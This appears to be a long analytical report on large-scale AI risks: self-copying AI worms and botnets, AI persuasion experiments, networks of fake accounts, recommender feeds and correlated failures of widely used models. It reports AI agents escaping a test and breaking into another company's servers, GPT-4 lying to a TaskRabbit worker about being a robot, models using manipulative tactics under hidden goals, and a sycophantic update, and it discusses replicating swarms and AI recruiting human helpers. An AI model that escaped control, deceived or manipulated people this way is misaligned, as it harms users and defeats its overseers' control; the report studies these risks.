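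Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, studied selection of this kind among much simpler programs. The experiment started with random 32-byte programs, which changed through mutation and by interacting in pairs. Some evolved the ability to copy themselves without being programmed to. When the experiment let programs that solved a mathematical problem interact more often, compact and robust ways of copying appeared sooner. This shows that selection can shape self-copying software, but the experiment had no language models or defenders, so it doesn't show how fast this would happen among AI agents.

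Selection might favour small models. Alexwasburne cites a rule from ecology that, when species compete for one limiting resource, the winner is the one that can keep reproducing at the lowest level of that resource. If the limiting resource is memory, the winner would be the smallest model that can still copy itself. But larger, more capable models would have an advantage where machines are better defended.

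Selection could also turn misuse into loss of control. Suppose a criminal releases an AI worm with orders to send back stolen money. A copy whose notes omit that order has more time to spread, and no money transfers to expose it. If such copies arise and last longer than the others, most of the worm's copies may eventually no longer follow anyone's orders. This is speculative. Software copies its files exactly, so differences would come mainly from the notes the models write, and an order stored elsewhere would be harder to lose.

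### Amodei's warning and its critics

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He thought this might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, at least 20 times the estimate for NotPetya.

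The warning drew on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have been catastrophic, according to Perfil's *La carta de Amodei* (2026). He called the botnet a worry and described what a swarm might be able to do, but he did not predict that one would take over the internet. He named the period from March to September 2027.

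A botnet of two million devices that doubled every three days would reach half of the world's roughly 20 billion connected devices in less than six weeks, after 12 or 13 doublings. The main obstacle, though, is that devices have different weaknesses and different owners, and many have no serious weakness that anyone knows of. Amodei's warning is therefore plausible only if AI agents become able to find new ways into a very large share of all devices faster than people can repair them. Agents as good as GPT-6 Astra at breaking into networks make this less far-fetched than it was a year ago, but they run on large private models that very few hijacked machines could hold.

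In an October post, Anthropic tried to show how a replicating model might get around two common objections, that models are too large to move and that they could not find enough computing power. Geo News (2026) reported that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Martin said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells access to private models and the post was about open-weight ones. The post's measurements support Martin's view of the present danger, because a fleet with the power of 40 ageing chips is not an emergency.

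Zhou and Freeman answer that slow replicators are an early sign of faster future ones that could break into better-defended machines or steal access to hosted models. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that future systems might use data-centre chips to grow faster, though the experiments did not show this.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and the history of botnets supports that. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worries more about the new part, a worm that can improvise ways to take over devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the possibility is reasonable to consider but warns against treating it as a prediction. Ji told reporters that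 the likelihood is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

### What could a surviving population do?

At first, a surviving population of AI copies would probably send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic, as botnets already do. It could also run scams that require conversation, or search its victims' files for secrets worth selling. Human criminals also do all of this, and they have better computers.

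A population of copies could become more capable without any effort by its makers. If someone published a better open-weight model that could run on the same machines, the copies could download it and pass it on. Defenders who had tolerated a weak population might find a year later that it was running a much stronger model on the same stolen hardware. The copies could also keep running after whoever released them was arrested, and the police would have nobody to threaten or bargain with.

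The most serious danger would come from many copies acting at once. Copies that had spread quietly into hospitals, water companies and electricity networks could attack them all on the same day, and repair crews could not help everyone. Copies on television boxes could do little more than flood networks with traffic, so an attack like this would require copies inside much more important machines.

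Selection would probably work against such an attack, because copies that do noticeable damage give the owners of infected machines a reason to look for them. Copies that use a little spare computing power may go unnoticed for years, as Conficker did. A population that nobody directs might therefore become a lasting nuisance, but a person who could give it orders might be willing to lose all of it in a single attack.

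## How far can AI change minds by talking to millions of people?

More than a billion people already talk to an AI system every week, so a system could reach people without hijacking any machines. Some researchers worry that a system talking privately with so many people could change what they believe, how they vote or where they send their money, or recruit some of them to act for it. Such a system would have to be good at conversation, but it could still be far worse than a person at long projects, practical judgement or physical work.

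Current models already change people's opinions in text chats more than champion debaters do. It is much less clear that they can shift the opinions of whole populations. The most effective method requires people to sit through an argument, while a method that could reach nearly every user had almost no effect when researchers tested it for eight weeks.

### How many people do AI assistants reach?

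OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people on Earth, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Meta reported more than a billion users for its assistant, Meta AI, in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that Google and Meta count monthly users, so their figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Adding the three figures would also overstate the total number of users, because many people use more than one assistant.

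About 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, according to an internal OpenAI document described in Главком's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів*, which summarises a New York Times report. An assistant talks to each user separately, and usually nobody else reads what it wrote. A television channel can also have a huge audience, but it sends everyone the same words in public, where rivals and journalists can answer them.

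### What makes a conversation persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions about 10 points more than in a control group. A written message from the same model moved them about 7.

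Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that a model's size made some difference to how persuasive it was, but extra training in persuasion made more. Instructing the model to fill its answers with facts also helped a lot. Tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and background did little, although many people have feared such tailoring since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used data from millions of Facebook profiles.

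In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The study also included professional canvassers. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

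| Who did the persuading | Average shift on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Speed seems to explain most of the gap between AI and the best human persuaders, but it gives a model the lead only if the model already argues as well as a champion debater.

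Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. A model that invents facts may therefore be very effective for propaganda even if it is too unreliable for research.

### Do people act on what AI tells them?

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence above what the control group gave. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

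*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions. But the conversations that change opinions most are not always the ones that lead people to act. To get people to act, an AI system would have to be good at a somewhat different task from changing opinions.

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending in Controlled*. The model was best at influencing financial decisions and worst at influencing health decisions, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about health. When researchers told it to manipulate people, it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses. When they gave it a hidden goal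 but didn't tell it to manipulate, it used such tactics in 8.8% of responses, and some participants' beliefs still changed. How often the model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

People may also follow advice that nobody designed to persuade them. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some of the roughly 4,000 American participants talked with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how participants' inflation expectations affected their plans and their actual spending.

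These decisions are all small, though. Most participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and someone who gives a few pence to a famous charity may refuse to give £500 to an unknown one.

### How many people does an average shift convert?

A 10-point average shift does not mean that the AI converted 10% of people. Suppose 100 people start at 30 on the agreement scale and all move to 40. The average rises by 10 points, but they all still disagree. If instead 20 of them moved from 30 to 80 and the rest stayed at 30, the average would also rise by 10 points, but 20 people would have changed sides.

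The number of people who change sides can also be much higher than the average shift suggests, because many start near the middle. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of participants who initially opposed the position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for human persuaders.

Votes are harder to change. Before the 2024 US presidential election, researchers had likely Trump voters talk for about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris. This moved them 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). About one in 25 respondents in the American experiment and roughly one in ten in similar experiments in Canada and Poland changed their intended vote, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters*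 (2025). People may not vote the way they tell a survey they will.

Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle past about 14% of other people, while a shift of 0.034 moves them past about 1%.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Those two numbers come from the experiment that best matches the worry about assistants with a hidden agenda. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive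 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. A 21-point shift means that 21 more people in every 100 take the new side than would have otherwise. This is a net figure, so 25 people may have switched to that side and four away from it.

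The covert result is an average over everyone who got the modified chatbot, including anyone who seldom raised the topic. The small effect could mean that hidden arguments are weak, or that the topic rarely came up. A chatbot could bring up politics more often, but users might then notice. Such a small effect is also hard to distinguish from zero in groups of about a thousand people.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have an openly persuasive conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports this conclusion. A model changed people's political answers when it had explicit instructions to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when it simply gave them information.

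The result may not carry over to questions on which people want advice, such as which candidate to choose, because people who ask are already willing to listen. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes how Princeton University researchers had people in five US states with close Senate races put such questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Before the November 2026 election, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. About a week afterwards it did so in 34 of 616, or 5.5%, mostly favouring Democrats. OpenAI was not using its reach to tell people how to vote, but ChatGPT's behaviour changed within weeks, so an audit in October was a poor guide to how it would behave in November.

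### How do small effects add up?

The total effect depends on four quantities:

people changed = people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that remains × (1 − share that rivals cancel)

Suppose a country has 50 million voters, and 20 million of them use the same assistant. If the assistant covertly gets 1% of its users to switch from one candidate to another, the effect lasts until election day, and nobody counters it, then 200,000 votes change sides. That is 0.4% of the total. Each switch changes the gap between the two candidates by two votes, so the gap moves by 0.8 percentage points, which is enough to reverse only a very close election.

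Now suppose the assistant argues openly, with an effect of 21 points, but only 1% of its users agree to the conversation. It reaches 200,000 people and changes 42,000 votes. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, that number falls to about 17,000. The covert method changes far more votes in this example, even though it has less than a twentieth of the effect on each person. About 12% of users would have to take part for open argument to match it.

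Nothing in the experiments suggests that the assistant could combine the strength of open argument with the reach of covert argument. If it could, it would change 4.2 million votes and could decide almost any election. Both calculations also err on the high side, because they use effects measured on an economic policy, and people are less willing to change their choice of candidate.

Reaching people costs much more than writing messages for them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it, both of which must happen for a person to be persuaded. They estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, according to Simon. The saving is useful to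 a campaign but modest, given that AI has made the text almost free.

Simon expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. This objection is strong for campaigns and foreign governments, which have to find an audience. It is weaker for a company that runs a popular assistant, or for the model itself if it had aims of its own, because users come to them. They would still have to argue either openly, in which case users could decline to engage, or covertly, which has had little effect so far.

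### Do the effects last?

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. For the 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants no longer gave measurably more after about four and a half months.

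Fading matters less if the conversation happens the day before an election, or if the person has to be persuaded only once, for example to send money. It also matters less if people keep talking to the same system. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. The effect would then level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points just after each conversation. That assumes people respond as strongly to the tenth argument as to the first, which seems doubtful.

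### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

If two equally persuasive campaigns reach the same people, much of their influence should cancel out. AI can argue against false beliefs as well as for them. Researchers tested a chatbot called DebunkBot on 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy theories about either the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot could counter these beliefs even while little was known about the events, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

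But a rival cannot answer an argument it never sees. Rivals can reply to a misleading television advertisement, while a misleading answer given in private chats may reach millions of people before anyone outside the company notices a pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. If they do, two campaigns could pay for the same model and get unequal help from it.

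*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even brief education about AI gives people some protection. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment in Britain and the United States, respondents judged political outreach more harshly both when it came from an AI and when it tried to persuade them. This might make people less willing to start a conversation with an AI. Once they have started, knowing that it is an AI seems to offer little protection, since participants in the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments knew and changed their minds anyway.

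### Networks of false accounts

Someone without a popular assistant can try to reach people on social media by using AI to run many accounts that pose as humans. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues, predicts that such accounts will coordinate with little human direction, join online communities and make fringe opinions look popular. In *Weaponising AI* (2026), Olejnik expects political influence to come more from the volume of plausible, authoritative-sounding information than from psychological profiling.

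Copies make this kind of false consensus cheap. If 10,000 accounts each posted ten 150-word comments a day, at about 200 tokens per comment, they would use 20 million tokens. That would cost $1,000 a day at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million, and much less with a weaker model. Typing the same comments at 50 words a minute would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour days. A reader who sees a hundred of these accounts agree may assume that a hundred people reached the same view independently, when a single model wrote all the comments.

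Writing the posts is only part of the work. Each account also needs an identity that gets past the platform's checks and enough followers for people to see its posts. Copies of one model also tend to come up with the same ideas. For example, most of Anthropic's agents chose the same name for their code. Platforms can search for this kind of similarity.

The best-known field test was on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted comments there from AI-run accounts, some of which pretended to have relevant personal experience. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the AI comments were better than human ones at changing minds. But Reddit threatened legal action and the university said it would not publish the findings, so they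 are hard to check (Asimov's Addendum, *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)*, 2025). The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, so they were an unusually receptive audience.

Known political operations have achieved less. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that Chinese users of ChatGPT had tried to stir up opposition to data centres in the United States, but conceded that the effort had little effect, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*. Earlier operations run by people also struggled to reach a wide audience. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1% of the American Twitter users in their sample accounted for 70% of exposure to Russia's false accounts during the 2016 election. They found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

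Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reported that the sociologist Robb Willer thought AI agents might flood social media during the 2026 US midterm elections to divide voters. Two weeks after the vote, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. This is good evidence against very large effects, which would be hard to miss. Small effects could easily go undetected, because a shift of 1 percentage point is well within the error of an ordinary opinion poll and a covert operation would try to stay unnoticed.

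### Recruiting people to help

An AI system could recruit human helpers without persuading the average person. Tadepalli describes the worry that a system unable to act in the world could persuade people to act on its behalf. If one person in 100,000 would do something harmful at a chatbot's request, a system that sent the request to 10 million people would find about 100 helpers. Reach matters far more here than in an election, where 100 people would rarely change the result.

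The other 9,999,900 people would refuse, and if only one in a thousand of them reported the request, the developer would receive about 10,000 complaints and could switch the system off. A more careful system would first look for people who seemed lonely, angry or sympathetic to its aims, and their personal conversations would give it plenty of evidence. But choosing the right people and keeping them loyal and quiet for weeks takes long-term judgement that current models lack.

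An AI system could get people's help by paying them, which is easier than changing their beliefs. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The researchers had set up much of the exchange, and the favour was trivial. Criminals already use job advertisements to recruit people who forward parcels or move money without knowing they are helping with a crime. An AI system could place thousands of such advertisements, but it would need money to pay the workers and a plan that split a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks.

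## What happens when one system's faults reach all its users at once?

A system does not need much intelligence to affect the whole world if enough people use it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wrote that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people, in a passage that Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Russell was worried about systems whose designers wanted only more clicks and had no message to spread, because a mistake in such a system's goal affects all its users at once.

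### Do feeds make people more predictable?

Companies typically design social media feeds to get as many clicks as possible. Russell argued that changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become easier to predict, works better than showing them what they already like. Suppose a feed shows everyone 100 posts a day, and a political moderate clicks on 10 of them while a committed partisan clicks on 15. If the feed turns the moderate into a partisan, it gets five more clicks every day. Russell thought people with extreme views were more predictable, so feeds would push users towards extremes. Nobody has to plan this, because training by trial and error strengthens whatever raises clicks.

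The argument works best for an algorithm trained to maximise clicks over weeks or months. Training an algorithm to maximise only the next click doesn't reward it for changing people's preferences, though it may still change them by accident. Changing preferences is also much harder than finding out what people already like, so it might produce too few extra clicks for the algorithm to learn from.

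Russell's evidence was mostly theoretical. In a 2022 interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, he argued that hundreds of small nudges a day can move people a long way. But he said the claim came from mathematical models, and that social media companies kept the data that could test it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built one such model with Russell in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). An algorithm trained for long-term engagement drove simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted algorithm did so less strongly. The result shows the mechanism can work, but the simulated users followed rules from earlier research, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the effect on real people "has yet to be measured".

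Experiments with real users have found small effects or none. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users, for example by showing posts in chronological order. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had no detectable effect on polarisation. Its own experiment used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Feeds with more constructive or less divisive posts reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction was equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. The extension did not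 work on phones, so a platform that changed its own feed might have a larger effect.

The strongest evidence on Russell's side comes from an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched some users from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithmic one. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. The algorithm also led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. But it had no detectable effect on which party they supported. Another controlled experiment, in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), found that personalised rankings that reward engagement made audiences more polarised.

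These experiments measured people's attitudes, and none showed that an algorithm had changed people to make their clicks easier to predict. X's algorithm might simply promote posts that happen to be conservative. The evidence supports the claim that a simple algorithm can shift the views of many people at once, but Russell's explanation of why it would do so remains largely untested.

### Why is a shared error worse than many separate ones?

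A correlated failure is a fault that appears in every instance, or for every user, at once because they all share one model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a region where every farmer plants the same crop, so a single disease can destroy the whole harvest.

Suppose a million people need advice on the same question, and any adviser has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer. In one case, 1,000 independent advisers each serve 1,000 people. In the other, everyone asks one AI model, which gives them all the same answer.

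| | 1,000 independent advisers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that nobody is harmed | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that at least 30,000 are harmed | less than 1 in a million | 1% |
| Chance that all 1 million are harmed | effectively zero | 1% |

The average harm is the same, but only the shared model has a realistic chance of harming everyone. That chance grows with the number of questions. Over 100 unrelated questions of this kind, the model has about a 63% chance of giving everyone a harmful answer to at least one.

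Harming a million people at once can be much worse than harming them a few at a time. A bank can cope if bad advice leads 10,000 customers to withdraw their savings over a year, but it may collapse if a million do so on the same morning. People are also less likely to discover an error when everyone they could ask has received the same answer.

Human advisers are not fully independent either, since they attend the same universities and read the same newspapers. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then n advisers are worth only this many independent ones:

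effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.01, 1,000 advisers are worth about 91 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a far higher correlation, about 0.68, between copies of one model. At that level, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million copies are worth about 1.5.

Using models from different companies protects against shared faults less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. However, some questions have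 one especially tempting wrong answer, which independent models would also tend to choose. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" always depends on how much we would expect independent models to agree.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate the danger of relying on a single algorithm. Their main example is hiring. If every company used the same algorithm, the same number of people would still get jobs, because the number of jobs would not change. This is a good answer to the worry that a shared algorithm would increase unemployment, but it does not apply to advice, because any number of people can receive the same wrong answer.

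### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it too flattering. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT to celebrate their hunger, it did, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

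OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the behaviour that scores well. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. As in Russell's example, the training rewarded what users clicked on, which was not always good for them.

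OpenAI's tests did not catch the model's flattery. The results of the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, which is an upper limit on the number affected, since some will not have used the updated model during those days.

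Trials with a small group of users can also miss rare but serious harms. Suppose a fault leads one user in 100,000 to make a disastrous decision. A trial with 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including no such case, while a release to 500 million would lead to about 5,000. Even then, the pattern might be hard to see, because each case would look like an isolated misfortune.

### How many users are in crisis?

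OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The last column applies the same rates to the 1.2 billion weekly users ChatGPT had in September 2026, though the rates may have changed since.

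| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million users | Of 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows cannot be added together, because some people appear in more than one.

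These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are mentally ill or suicidal, and some of them may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 cases. To find out whether a chatbot makes people worse, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version.

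ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis are a better measure of a shared fault. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The earlier version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 27% of them, and an updated version in 92%. The earlier version would have done much better in ordinary use, but everyone in crisis who used it was relying on a model with the same weakness.

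### Wrong answers about voting

Errors about voting are easier to count because a question about a deadline has a right answer. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Researchers took common questions from Google's search suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

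In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one example from NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Claude told a Michigan voter that the registration deadlines were later than they were.

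Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the ordinary website. The nonprofit said it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

An error rate does not show whether the errors are correlated. Suppose 10,000 people in each of ten states ask a chatbot about their voting deadline, and one answer in ten is wrong. The chatbot might mislead 1,000 people in every state, or all 10,000 in a single state. The total is the same, but the second pattern is much more likely to change the result of a close race.

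Different chatbots can also fail together because they rely on the same sources. In late October, a video probably altered with AI falsely accused a Senate candidate in Texas of sexual misconduct. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews all repeated the claim when researchers asked about it, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Chatbots share reliable sources too. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used or recommended information from one nonprofit, Democracy Works. This probably makes their answers more accurate, but a mistake by Democracy Works could reach the users of all three.

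Wrong answers from chatbots do not necessarily leave voters worse informed, because people might otherwise have relied on something less accurate. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that about one in eight British voters consulted chatbots around a general election, and finds little evidence that this made them less informed. But a bias shared by popular chatbots can matter even if most of their facts are right. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that before the Dutch election of October 2025, one in ten citizens planned to ask a chatbot how to vote, and the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots greatly over-recommended two of the 15 parties.

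### Can one fix reach everyone?

A company that controls a shared model can also correct it for everyone at once. OpenAI removed the flattering update in about a day, and nobody could retrain 1,000 human advisers that quickly. Gemini and Copilot stopped repeating the false claim about the Texas candidate after fact-checkers debunked it. Hedden and Raghavan add that faults such as discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

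But the same control lets a company introduce a new fault or remove a safeguard just as quickly. Before the midterms, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to people who asked for voting advice, according to CITP Blog. About a week after the election, it cited Democracy Works in none of them. People had less need for voting information by then, but the change shows that a safeguard can disappear completely.

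A fast correction also does not always undo the harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand, and disruption at airlines and hospitals lasted for days. Correcting a chatbot's answer does not help a voter who has already missed the deadline. On X, people kept following the activists they had found through the algorithm even after researchers switched it off.

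The harm from a shared fault depends on how soon someone notices it. Users spotted the flattery within days because it was obvious in a single conversation. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients might go unnoticed for months, since no patient would see enough answers to detect the pattern. Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the damage if the fault shows up before everyone else gets the update.

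Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so people may keep using a faulty version for years after a better one comes out. Anthropic's replication test of October 2026, for example, used Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released more than two years earlier.

Users may also resist a correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained about losing a model they were attached to, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. In OpenAI's tests that October, experts found that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations that showed emotional reliance on the chatbot. The users most attached to GPT-4o may therefore have had the greatest need for the replacement.

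## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

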